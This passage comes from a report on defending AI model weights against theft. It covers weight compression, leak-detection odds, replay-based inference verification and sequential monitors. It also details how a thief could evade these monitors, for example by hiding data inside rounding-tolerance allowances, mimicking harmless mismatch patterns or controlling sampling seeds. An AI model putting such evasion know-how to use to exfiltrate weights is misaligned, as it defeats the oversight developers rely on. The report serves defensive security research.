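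However, those recovery rates overstate how much the ten bits help. In a control experiment, Haiku answered its own questions without Opus and did nearly as well on most tests. On school math problems, it recovered 19% alone and 23% with Opus. On the hardest general test, Humanity's Last Exam, it recovered 6.5% alone and 7.9% with Opus, and on one set of competition problems it did slightly better alone. The 72% comes from 12 problems, of which Haiku recovered 67% without help. Much of the benefit seems to come from making the small model check its work, which a developer could do without sending anything across the boundary.

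Opus also had the correct answer when it replied to the questions. A model serving real customers would not, and a wrong "yes" can lead the small model further astray. Some failures came from Haiku's choice of questions. It sometimes checked every step of a solution whose starting point was wrong, or asked about a program's style instead of its bug. Asking 100 questions instead of 10 helped only slightly and inconsistently. When Opus wrote the questions as well, Haiku recovered 52% of the programming problems instead of 38%, but then the questions would also have to cross the boundary. All the tests had answers that a grader could mark right or wrong, so the method's performance on open-ended requests is unknown.

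Rinberg and colleagues therefore propose the ten questions as the first of several options. The developer would try them, check inside the zone whether the small model's revised answer is good enough, and, if not, send a brief rewrite or the compressed full text. Nearly all of the traffic would then come from answers that need the full text. If ten bits were enough for a fifth of answers and the rest went out in full, compressed with the help of adapters, 1 TB a day would shrink to 72 GB instead of 90 GB, and a thief would need 14 days instead of 11 to steal a 1 TB file.

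## How much smaller a thief can make the file

A developer can lower the cap by compressing the model's answers, but a thief can compress the weights. The thief can accept more damage from compression than the developer, who has to run the compressed model for customers every day. The thief only has to move the file once, and can then expand it to full size and repair it with further training.

### Unused bits in the stored numbers

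BF16, a common 16-bit format, uses one bit for a weight's sign, eight for its rough size (the exponent) and seven for its exact value within that range. The exponent can represent a huge range of sizes, but nearly all trained weights are close to zero. In recent language models, *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) found only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents, some far more common than others, so the eight bits carry only about 2.6 bits of information. Encoding the exponents in fewer bits shrinks the file to about 70% of its original size without changing any weights. *ZipServ* (2026) found the same pattern in open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and put the theoretical limit at a compression factor of about 1.5, or two-thirds of the original size.

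The other eight bits look almost random, so compressing them saves little. *LCT* (2026) calculates that for numbers drawn from a bell curve, compressing all 16 bits together saves less than a tenth of a bit more than compressing the exponent alone. To shrink the file further, a thief has to give up precision. Models still work fairly well with less precise weights, because each step of the computation adds up thousands of products, and small errors in the weights partly cancel out.

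### Quantization at four bits and below

Developers already give up precision when they quantize models for serving. Storing 16-bit weights in 8 bits halves the file. *EntroPack* (2026) reports that common 4-bit formats take 4.25 to 4.5 bits per parameter, including scaling factors, which makes the file 3.6 to 3.8 times smaller than at 16 bits. A thief who breaks into servers running such a copy gets the smaller file without having to quantize the model. Kimi K3's published size of 1.56 TB already includes this reduction.

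In *GSQ*, Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues (2026) compressed Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model of nearly frontier size. Moonshot stores the model at about 4.5 bits per parameter. The researchers cut most of its weights to 2.13 bits, which would shrink the file from about 560 GB to 270 GB. The smaller model did about as well as the original in mathematics and lost at most 3.4 points on tests of long documents. Its coding score rose from 61.4 to 69.4. Compression is unlikely to have improved its coding, so some of these differences probably come from the tests themselves.

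The clear loss was on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where the score fell from 89.3 to 76.6. Dadgarnia and colleagues attribute this partly to the sample text they used to decide how to round the weights, which was mostly mathematics and code. The gap was much smaller when they compressed the next version, Kimi-K2.6, using more varied text. The choice of sample text seems to affect which abilities the compressed model keeps, and a thief may not need all of them.

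Smaller models lose more accuracy when compressed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25, *GEMQ* (2026) reports that the 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from 54.9 to 28.6 at 2 bits. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports that Mixtral 8x7B, which is about three times as large, fell from 67.9 to 64.8 at 3 bits and to 50.3 at 2 bits. Dadgarnia and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 at 2.13 bits. The 8-billion-parameter version lost an average of 5.2 points over five tests, and the 70-billion-parameter version lost 3.4.

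Compression methods are also getting better. GPTQ, an older and widely used method, lowered the larger Llama's score from 79.0 to 57.4 at 2.25 bits, while the newer method kept it at 75.6 with slightly fewer bits. A developer who bases a cap on today's best compression therefore needs to leave a margin for later improvements.

### How much knowledge a parameter can hold

A model file cannot be compressed below the amount of information it stores without losing some of that information. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge models of many sizes can store. They trained the models on biographies of invented people with random birth dates, home towns, universities and employers, so they knew exactly how many bits of fact the text contained.

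The models stored up to 2 bits of knowledge per parameter if each fact appeared a thousand times during training, and about 1 bit if it appeared a hundred times. Rounding the finished weights to 8 bits lost none of this knowledge, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. An ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much as a model with 32 experts and the same total number of parameters, even though the model with experts used under 9% of its parameters at a time. The experts that are idle at any moment in a model like Kimi K3 are therefore probably full of knowledge too.

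Other experiments give different limits. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter in models trained on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Going from 16-bit to 32-bit weights raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added bits stored no extra data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for models that had to memorize random labels.

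At 2 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 could hold 0.7 TB of knowledge, a little under half its published size. At 3.6 bits, it could hold 1.26 TB. If the model were full, a thief could not shrink the file below this capacity without losing facts. But real models are probably far from full. Allen-Zhu and Li found that adding seven times as much useless text to the training data could reduce the useful knowledge a model stored by a factor of 20, and much of the web is text of this kind.

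A thief may also be able to leave out most of the facts stored in a model. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 factual questions, ranging from common knowledge to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Newer open models answered hardly more of them correctly than older ones of the same size. General capability per parameter, by contrast, doubles about every three and a half months, according to an earlier estimate that Li cites. Li concludes that reasoning and other skills can be packed into fewer parameters, while facts have to be stored one by one. A thief who mainly wants the skills could look up many of the facts elsewhere, so a useful copy could probably be smaller than the capacity figures, which give the minimum size of a complete copy.

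Heavy quantization seems to remove rare facts first. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) tested models on 2,000 questions after rounding their intermediate results, rather than their weights, to 4 bits. Each model lost 139 to 164 answers it had previously got right and gained only 44 to 58 that it had previously got wrong. The facts that the fewest models knew were lost first. In *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), heavily quantized small models still wrote rare words that they could no longer define. A single overall score can hide this damage. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) describes a compressed model that could still classify financial texts but had largely lost the ability to answer questions about numbers.

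### Compressing a model only to move it

Most compression research aims for models that still run fast, which restricts the format of the compressed weights. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), Brown, Rivera and colleagues dropped that requirement. They compressed two small open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B (roughly 1.5 and 7 billion parameters), expanded them back to full size, and trained them further on public text to repair the damage. This repair training used 1 billion tokens for the smaller model, about 0.014% of the 7 trillion it was originally trained on, and only 50 million for the larger one.

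| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression factor | MMLU score | Prediction error on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | 1 | 56.5 | 3.28 |
| | 2.03 | 7.9 | 55.5 | 3.33 |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 | 3.69 |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 | 4.27 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | 1 | 70.5 | 2.55 |
| | 3.01 | 5.3 | 65.5 | 2.81 |
| | 2.26 | 7.1 | 61.2 | 3.16 |
| | about 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 | 3.22 |

The paper's claim of 16-fold compression without much loss is based on the smaller model's result at 1.15 bits, though the factor is closer to 14. A control experiment shows that the thief still needs the stolen weights, because the repair training restores what the compressed file still contains and teaches the model almost nothing new. When Brown and colleagues gave the same training to a model with random weights, it scored 25.6 on MMLU, no better than guessing.

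The last column of the table shows that the smaller model's prediction error rises by 0.41 at 1.15 bits, which means that it gives the correct next token about a third less probability on average. The MMLU score barely reflects this, perhaps because the test's questions draw mostly on well-known facts, but the thief's model would be noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

The larger model did much worse, probably because it got about a hundredth as much repair training per parameter as the smaller one. At 2.26 and 3.01 bits, it scored about the same as with AQLM, an existing method designed for fast inference, so without much repair the new approach had no advantage at those sizes. At about 1.5 bits, the new approach beat AQLM by 48.5 to 34.0. But a thief would have been better off with the smaller model at 2.03 bits, which scored 55.5 and would take up less than a third of the space.

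The evidence is much weaker for the most dramatic claim, that a thief might compress Llama-3-70B 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter. Brown and colleagues found that the compressed weights differed little from the originals, but they lacked the computing power to fully test the compressed model.

There are reasons to doubt that such a model would work. If weights were independent draws from a bell curve, the smallest error that any method could achieve would be

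error ÷ variance of the weights = 2^(−2 × bits per parameter)

At 2 bits this error is 6%, and at 0.1 bits it is 87%. Replacing every weight with zero gives 100%, so almost nothing would be left at 0.1 bits. Real weights have some patterns that a good method can use, but the paper's low error may have a simpler cause. It reports the error in absolute terms, and large models tend to have smaller individual weights, so the error can look tiny even if most of the information is gone. Dadgarnia and colleagues' results also suggest that 0.1 bits is too few. With the best method they compared, the closely related Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters lost 1.7 points on average at 2 bits, which would be odd if a twentieth of those bits were enough.

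### From small models to the frontier

The range of 16 to 100 times is also measured from a model stored at 16 bits per parameter. If a developer already stores a model at about 4.5 bits, as Moonshot does with Kimi K3, the same compression makes the file only 4.5 to 28 times smaller. The next table shows how each level of compression would affect Kimi K3 under the earlier cap of 52 GB a day, if the results carried over to that model.

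| Bits per parameter | Factor from 16 bits | Size of Kimi K3 | Time to leave | Evidence at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5, as published | 3.6 | 1.56 TB | 30 days | Moonshot's own format |
| 3.01 | 5.3 | 1.05 TB | 20 days | Qwen2-7B lost 5 points on MMLU |
| 2.13 | 7.5 | 0.75 TB | 14 days | Kimi-K2.5 lost 13 points on GPQA Diamond but little in coding or mathematics |
| 1.15 | 14 | 0.40 TB | 8 days | Qwen2-1.5B lost 1.6 points on MMLU |
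| 0.58 | 28 | 0.20 TB | 4 days | Qwen2-1.5B lost 8 points on MMLU |
| 0.1 | 160 | 0.035 TB | 16 hours | Weight error only, no full test |

A developer with a 4-bit frontier model should assume that a thief can halve the file, since Dadgarnia and colleagues have done this with a trillion-parameter model. Shrinking it to a quarter of its size seems plausible for a thief who has the resources to repair the compressed model. Much larger reductions are speculative, but a developer can't safely ignore the possibility.

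Several things could help a thief shrink the file further. Large models lose less quality than small ones at the same number of bits per parameter. A government could also spend far more on repair than an academic group. Even if repair took the same share of training as it did for Qwen2-1.5B, it would cost about 1/7,000 as much as the original training. Dadgarnia and colleagues also credit an earlier method, QMoE, with compressing Google's 2021 Switch Transformer, which has over a trillion parameters, to below 1 bit per parameter. But that model was trained on little text for its size by current standards, so it was probably easier to compress.

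However, much of a frontier model's value comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that the developer keeps private, and repairing a compressed model with public text might not restore what that training added. Small errors also matter more in long tasks. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right completes 200 steps without a mistake 82% of the time, but at 99.5% that falls to 37%. MMLU cannot measure this kind of damage because each question needs only one short answer.

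Brown and Mazeika claimed compression of up to 16-fold in an earlier workshop paper, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* Rinberg and colleagues cite that paper as a qualification to the statement that weights are generally harder to compress than text. The question remains unsettled, since nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on a model anywhere near the frontier.

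### How compression changes the odds of a theft

Brown and colleagues also estimate how long a theft would take. They imagine a thief who has already taken over the servers and who hides the weights inside answers to accounts that the thief controls. The time this takes is

days = compressed size in bits ÷ (output per user per day in bits × accounts controlled × usable fraction)

The estimate for a model like GPT-4 assumes 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 2.88 × 10¹³ bits. It also assumes that each user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits, and that the thief controls 200,000 of 100 million accounts. If the usable fraction, meaning the share of each answer that can carry hidden data, is 0.1, the thief gets 4.8 × 10⁹ bits a day, which is 0.6 GB of the 3 TB the service sends out. At that rate, stealing the uncompressed file takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. Stealing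 a file compressed 32-fold takes 188 days.

If the developer has a fixed chance p of catching the thief each day, a theft that takes n days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1%, compressing the file raises the thief's chance of success from about 0.2% to 83%.

The assumptions at both ends of this comparison make the effect of compression larger. A 32-fold reduction leaves 0.5 bits per parameter, slightly below the level at which Qwen2-1.5B lost 8 points on MMLU, and a developer may already store the model at fewer than 16 bits. Compressing Kimi K3's published file to 1.15 bits per parameter would cut the time the theft takes from 2,600 days to 671 and raise the thief's odds of success from 7% to 51%. The assumed chance of detection matters just as much. At 0.1% a day, a developer takes almost three years on average to notice an intruder. If the chance were 1% a day, the thief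 with the 32-fold compressed file would succeed only 15% of the time.

The type of output makes an even bigger difference than compression.

| What each user receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same and one picture | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

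These figures assume that everything a user receives comes directly from the servers that hold the weights. If separate servers produce the finished media, as Brown and colleagues also suggest, the thief can use only the language model's own output. If that output is text, the figure in the first row applies.

The model's weakest assumption, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, is that the daily chance of detection stays the same however much data the thief sends out. A thief with 16 times as many accounts could take the uncompressed file in a year, and the formula would give a 69% chance of success, even though this thief would be sending out 16 times as much hidden data every day. Rinberg argues in *text compression can help secure model weights*, a 2026 blog post, that a thief who takes more is more likely to get caught. Monitoring can also add up weak signs of theft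 over many answers, as Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr propose in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026).

Compression looks even more important if, more realistically, the daily chance of detection rises faster than the amount taken. As an illustration, suppose it grows with the square of the amount taken and is again 0.1% at 0.6 GB a day. A thief who wants the uncompressed file within a year has to take almost 10 GB a day. The chance of detection is then about 27% a day, and success is practically impossible. A thief with the compressed file needs to take only 0.3 GB a day and succeeds 91% of the time. Whenever faster theft is disproportionately risky, a smaller file helps because the thief has less to take and can also take it more slowly.

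The model also leaves out the work of compressing the file, which the thief would have to do on the developer's own servers before sending anything. Brown and colleagues point out that the developer might notice this.

### Defenses that change the weights

Brown and colleagues consider upload limits one of the simplest and most effective defenses. They also tested three defenses that act on the weights.

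The first defense is to train the weights to resist compression. In one experiment, 100 million tokens of extra training that rewarded less patterned weights made a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 3% to 10% harder to compress, though the measurements were quite noisy. If the compressed file grew by that much, the 188-day theft would take 193 to 206 days. Unlike a large random key, weights have to produce a working model, and extra training can apparently make them only slightly more random without spoiling it.

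The second defense works on the same principle as Greenblatt's suggestion to regularly reorder the neurons. Brown and colleagues tested a related transformation, proposed by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, and found that a thief could undo much of it mathematically. They recovered a single layer with a few dozen steps of further training. Recovering all the layers together was much harder, so the defense still makes the thief's work harder. Adding noise to the weights made recovery less accurate but lowered the model's MMLU score by 6%, and Brown and colleagues expect that a skilled thief could filter out simple noise. This defense alone may not make partial copies worthless.

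Brown and colleagues found the third defense, forensic watermarking, the most promising. The developer makes tiny changes to selected weights to record which data center a particular copy was used in, and when. If the model is stolen and later found, the developer can read this mark, which helps to close the security gap and support a case in court. Adding the mark to one layer took a tenth of a second on a single chip. The mark remained fully readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens.

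That is about 800 times less training than the repair in the compression experiment, and the watermark test didn't include compression. Heavy compression discards small differences between weights, and the watermark is made of such differences, so it may not survive the kind of theft that the paper warns about. Brown and colleagues also didn't test whether a thief could remove the watermark deliberately. The developer needs the stolen weights to read the watermark, and getting them is possible if a criminal publishes them but unlikely if a government keeps them on its own servers.

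## Whether a slow leak can be noticed

A developer can read a watermark in stolen weights only after the thief has them. To stop a theft in progress, the developer has to notice it. That is harder when the thief takes very little at a time, a problem nuclear plants have also had for decades.

### Small amounts of uranium and long thefts of data

Nuclear security specialists distinguish abrupt theft, in which someone takes a large amount at once, from what the IAEA calls protracted theft, in which someone repeatedly takes small amounts. Walls and armed guards work mainly against abrupt theft. A plant relies on exit searches and its stock accounts to guard against protracted theft, and the accounts help only if the missing amount is larger than normal losses.

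In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole uranium enriched to 90%. Potter and Sokova (2002) describe this as the first significant case of nuclear trafficking in the former Soviet Union. Smirnov explained his method in a 1996 interview with the American television program Frontline. His job was to weigh the uranium and keep the records for it. When his colleagues went out to smoke, he filled a vial with about 60 grams of powder and hid it in his pocket. Nobody searched bags, and the exits had no radiation detectors. He kept doing this for three and a half months and stored the powder on his balcony. Investigators later put the total at 1,538 grams.

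The plant accepted losses of about 3%, because some material always spills or sticks to equipment. Smirnov lost less than that by working neatly, and he took some of the difference. In *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, Camp counts 25 to 30 removals and puts the total at 1% of the plant's material. On those figures, about 4.5 kg could have gone missing before the accounts showed a problem. Nobody at the plant noticed the theft until police arrested Smirnov at a railway station on his way to look for a buyer. They arrested him only because he was standing with neighbors they suspected of stealing batteries.

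The uranium he took was about an eighteenth of a significant quantity, far less than a bomb-maker would need, but his method is common. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the cases whose circumstances are unknown, someone took bulk material without anyone noticing, which suggests that insiders were involved in those too.

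Data thefts that last for months can also succeed. In 2013 the American security company Mandiant reported that a group of hackers it linked to the Chinese military had taken 6.5 TB from one organization over ten months. That is about 21 GB a day on average, well below the example cap of 52 GB a day used in earlier sections. At that rate, stealing Kimi K3's weights would take 73 days.

Smirnov succeeded because the plant's allowance for losses was larger than the amount he wanted. A developer looking for a slow leak has a similar problem, because a thief can avoid notice by staying within the variation the developer accepts as normal. How fast the thief can take the weights unnoticed depends largely on how much variation the developer accepts.

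### Answers to customers are the route that has to stay open

A developer can block or tightly limit most of the routes by which data leaves a data center. Engineers' remote connections and system logs, for example, can work under small data limits. But the model's answers still have to reach customers, and an attacker who controls the servers that run the model can hide data in those answers without changing the total volume of outgoing data.

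Rinberg and colleagues recommend letting a message out only if it matches an incoming request. This stops a compromised server from sending unrequested data, but the server could still send data in reply to an accomplice's requests.

In an earlier proposal, *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024), Karvonen suggested running a small language model over all outgoing text to check whether it looks natural. The model would measure the text's perplexity, which is how poorly the model predicts it. Ordinary prose has low perplexity, while a weights file crudely written out as text would look like gibberish and have very high perplexity. The developer could then block or investigate any high-perplexity text.

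The filter doesn't have to cover everything. Karvonen calculated that if 1 GB a day bypassed it, a thief would need 2,000 days to take a 2 TB file. Many false alarms would also do little harm, because the developer could let 100 MB of flagged text through each day and the same theft would take 20,000 days by that route. But a capable thief can hide data in text that reads naturally, and a filter that checks only how natural the text is will let it through. To catch this, the developer needs to know which text the model should have written.

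### Replaying a request with the same seed

Usually a language model could have given many reasonable answers to a request. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server picks one at random. However, the randomness comes from a seed, a number that the computer expands into a long series of random-looking numbers. The same seed always produces the same series. In the sampling method that Rinberg and colleagues tested, the server uses the series like this:

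chosen token = the token with the highest (log probability + random number from the seed)

Suppose the model is continuing the sentence "We drove to the". The table shows an example with three candidates.

| Token | Probability | Log probability | Number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beach | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.10 | −0.41 |
| coast | 0.3 | −1.20 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| shore | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.40 | −1.90 |

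With this seed, the next token has to be "coast". If the server sends "beach" instead, the customer sees nothing odd, and a perplexity filter scores the text as slightly more natural than the correct text. But anyone who knows the seed can tell that the server did not follow the procedure.

Inference verification uses this fact in four steps:

1. A logging system records each request and answer, along with the seed and the version of the model.
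2. A trusted computer, separate from the servers that answer customers, picks some of these records at random.
3. It runs the model once over the request and the recorded answer together, which gives the probabilities at every position in the answer.
4. It applies the recorded seed at each position and compares the token that should have appeared with the one that did.

The trusted computer works from the recorded answer instead of generating its own, because a single different token would change everything after it. This also takes less computing time, since a model generates tokens one after another but can process existing text all at once. Rinberg and colleagues say that processing existing text makes three to five times better use of the hardware when the text is short.

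The number of answers a developer has to check depends on how common the altered ones are. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one, whether the service sent out a million answers or a billion. If only one answer in 10,000 contains hidden data, the sample has to be about 46,000 for the same chance. The developer also has to recognize an altered answer when it appears in the sample.

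### Rounding as an allowance for losses

A difference between a replay and the original result doesn't prove a fault or an attack, because the small rounding differences that can spoil compressed answers also affect replays. They arise because computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers matters. With four digits of precision, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 leaves it there. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. AI chips add millions of numbers, and the order varies with the chip and the number of requests it processes together.

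These rounding differences are usually too small to change which token is chosen. In the table above, "coast" leads by 0.71, far more than rounding could make up. But if the two highest totals were almost equal, the server and the trusted computer could choose different tokens even without a leak.

Rinberg and colleagues sent the same request with the same seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini model 1,000 times. At about 95% of the points they recorded, all the answers that had been identical up to that point continued with the same token. The answers split between two tokens at about 5% of points and among more than two at 0.2%. When the researchers ran a small Llama model on their own equipment, 99.8% of points had a single continuation. Much of the variation in a commercial service therefore seems to come from how the provider runs the model.

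The verifier has to accept tokens that rounding could explain, and this is the room that a thief can use. At each position,

hidden bits ≤ log₂(number of tokens the verifier would accept)

If the verifier would accept only one token, the limit is zero, and if it would accept two, the limit is one bit. As a rough model, Rinberg and colleagues suppose that one position in 50 has two acceptable tokens and the rest have one. The limit then averages 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 17 bits if the server could send any token.

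The measured figure is higher, because some positions have more than two acceptable tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, the verifier left less than 0.5% of the channel usable. A theft is then at least 200 times slower, which is where their estimate of more than 200 days for a 1 TB model comes from. The verifier wrongly flagged about 0.01% of honest tokens. (The abstract's figure would mean 1%, apparently because a percent sign is missing.)

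This limit covers any method of hiding data, including ones nobody has thought of. But it was measured on ordinary conversations, and thieves with their own accounts can ask whatever they like. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, tested six models and found slowdowns of 146 to 254 times with ordinary requests but only 60 to 118 times when the attacker chose them. The lower range is safer for planning, and in the worst case the theft of the 1 TB file would take two months instead of seven.

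### What the developer still has to trust

Replaying requests shifts the security problem from the complicated, exposed inference servers to a few simpler systems that the attacker must not control. Rinberg and colleagues describe what these systems have to do.

The checks are reliable only if the trusted computer runs them correctly. An attacker who has broken into the inference servers may be able to break into this computer too, especially if it runs the same software. But it doesn't need to be fast, so a separate team can build it with simpler code and keep it almost completely disconnected from other systems. It also holds a copy of the weights, which could leak from it as well. Since it only has to report whether each answer passed, the developer can limit its outgoing data far more tightly than a customer-facing server's.

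The log has to contain what customers actually received, because replay will find nothing wrong if the server can send one answer and record another. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for this. Optical splitters on every cable copy all traffic to devices that compute hashes, short codes that change if anybody later alters the data. A gateway also removes information hidden in message timing or technical headers, which replaying the text would not reveal. This part of the system is still at the design stage, and the team expects a small group of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device.

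The attacker also must not know which answers the developer will check, or they could hide the data in the others. They must not be able to choose the seeds either. A server that could try many seeds could send a message through its choice of which to use, and every token would still pass the replay. The paper contradicts itself here, because its threat model lets outside users set their own seeds while its trust assumptions rule out any influence on them. A developer would be wise to follow the stricter version and generate all seeds in a protected system.

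### Adding up weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues limit how much can leak but leave it to the developer to decide when a series of mismatched tokens justifies an alarm. An alarm that responded to every mismatch would be useless, because Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found that between 41% and 87% of harmless answers contained at least one, depending on the model.

The gap between the two highest totals is more informative. In harmless traffic, 10% to 40% of tokens failed to match where the gap was smallest, compared with fewer than 0.1% where it was widest. The monitor that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built therefore looks for answers with mismatches at wide gaps and combines the evidence from many answers.

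It works like a gambler who bets that the server is leaking. The gambler starts with one dollar, and after each answer the monitor multiplies the stake by

factor = 1 + b × (event − q)

Here "event" is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch at a wide enough gap and 0 otherwise. The highest plausible rate of such answers in harmless traffic is q, which the developer measures beforehand. The monitor sets the size of the bet, b, using only earlier answers. If q is 10% and b is 5, an answer with such a mismatch multiplies the stake by 5.5, and any other answer halves it. On harmless traffic the average factor is (0.1 × 5.5) + (0.9 × 0.5) = 1, so the game is fair. A player who starts a fair game with one dollar has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200 dollars, however long they play. The monitor therefore starts with one dollar and raises the alarm when the stake reaches 200 dollars. In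 this example, four suspicious answers in a row would be enough to trigger the alarm, but three would not.

The actual monitor runs seven such games with different minimum gaps and averages the stakes. The chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, including 0.5% for unlucky measurements of q, even if the monitor runs for years. A security team can therefore check the result after every answer without increasing that risk.

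Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four open models, with 1,000 simulated series of 250 answers in each test. When the attacker did not know the seed, the monitor detected the leak in every series on every model, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. Given the leak rates and answer lengths in the experiment, fewer than 100 bytes would typically have escaped by then. If the developer checked only one answer in 10,000, the attacker could send about 10,000 times as much before the alarm, still less than 1 MB.

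An attacker who knows the seed can see which mismatches would look harmless and stay close to them. The results were much less even when the attacker knew the seed.

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Series caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 46% |
| | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 6% |
| | 0.026 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.024 | 0% |
| | 0.046 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.017 | 0% |
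| | 0.030 | 0% |

The last two models in the table are mixtures of experts, as Kimi K3 is. They produced three to four times as many harmless mismatches as the others, perhaps because a small rounding difference can send a token to different experts. The extra mismatches make a leak harder to notice. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that four models are too few to establish the cause. Even so, a developer with a mixture-of-experts model shouldn't assume that the other models' better results would apply to it.

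Keeping the seed from the attacker makes a large difference. An attacker who fully controls an inference server will probably find the seed there, so the developer would have to move the step that picks each token to a separate, protected system. That system would have to exchange data with the model for every token, which complicates the service.

More data might also reveal some of the missed leaks. The developer estimated q from just 125 harmless answers in each test, and the monitor has to assume the highest rate consistent with them. Even if none of the 125 answers contained a certain kind of mismatch, the formula gives a q of 5.6%. With 12,500 answers and no such mismatch, q would be 0.06%, and the monitor could detect much weaker leaks. More data would not help against a thief whose mismatches follow the harmless pattern exactly.

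The measurements also have to be taken before anyone tampers with the server. If a leak is already under way, the monitor will treat it as normal, much as Luch's accounts did with Smirnov's thefts when he kept the records. New software or a change in what customers ask can also make the measurements outdated.

### The cost of false alarms

Rinberg and colleagues sort tokens into three groups. A token is safe if rounding could plausibly explain it. Any other token is suspicious if the model ranked it among its most likely choices and dangerous if the model ranked it lower. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested a rule under which a developer raises the alarm at the first dangerous token. Within 250 answers, this rule gave a false alarm in at least 98% of the harmless series on every model. It also missed every series by the attacker who lacked the seed.

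The number of false alarms grows with the number of tokens checked. In the test with Qwen3-30B-A3B, 250 harmless answers contained about 70,000 tokens. If the verifier wrongly flags 0.01% of them, it will produce about seven false alarms. At that rate, DeepSeek's service, which generated 168 billion output tokens in a day, would have produced about 17 million. Even if the verifier checked only one answer in 10,000, staff would have about 1,700 false alarms a day to investigate and would soon stop taking alarms seriously.

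The rule missed these leaks because the simulated attacker used only tokens to which the model gave a high probability, and the rule classed such mismatches as suspicious, never as dangerous. But harmless rounding sometimes affected a low-probability token, which set off the alarm.

This is not quite a fair test of the earlier work, because Rinberg and colleagues designed their groups to limit how much data can escape and did not propose an alarm at the first dangerous token. A developer could also use the check as a gate, blocking each answer that fails and having the model rewrite it. A false alarm would then lead to some extra computing and delay instead of an investigation. But to get the full benefit, the developer would have to check every answer before sending it, not just a sample.

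After an alarm, the developer must decide what to investigate. A thief might spread the leak thinly over thousands of accounts or send it all from one machine. Evidence that builds up quickly when totaled by server may not be visible when totaled by customer, and vice versa. Rinberg and colleagues suggest starting with mild measures, such as reducing how much a suspicious account can receive, and isolating a machine if the signs continue.

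### Making replays exact

The Luch plant could have made Smirnov's theft harder by lowering the amount of uranium loss it accepted as normal. A developer can do something similar by removing the rounding differences, so that a thief could not use them to hide the theft.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of these differences are not random. Repeated runs gave results that were identical down to the last bit if the chip type, software, model setup and number of requests processed together stayed the same. The first three rarely change while a service is running, so the only extra number the server would need to record is how many requests it processed together at each step. The models that gave identical results included Qwen3-30B-A3B, on which the leaks had gone unnoticed.

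The exception was Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The software that unpacked its 4-bit weights added numbers in whatever order they became ready, so the result could change from run to run. Software that adds them in a fixed order exists, but a developer would have to choose it.

The trusted computer doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces every rounding step of several Nvidia chips. In one test on a small model, it matched all 71 million intermediate values. The program is slow, but it only has to check a random sample of records. Checking 3,200 records a day gives a 96% chance of finding a problem that affects one record in 1,000, and Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of processors.

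Developers can also change the software so that the number of requests no longer affects the rounding. An early version made models about 20% slower, but DeepSeek reports little slowdown with its V4 models. *Vosti* (2026), a paper on proving that such software works as intended, notes that two widely used open programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer similar modes.

With exact replays, the verifier would accept only one token at each position, and a single mismatch would justify an investigation. The developer would still depend on untampered logs and protected seeds. Nobody seems to have published a test of exact replays against a simulated theft, so the detection results from replays with rounding noise remain the best evidence of how much a thief could leak undetected.

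### How long an unnoticed theft would take

The highest leak rate that went completely unnoticed in the experiments was about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, the number of tokens needed to take a 1 TB file is

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 0.03 bits per token ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁴ tokens

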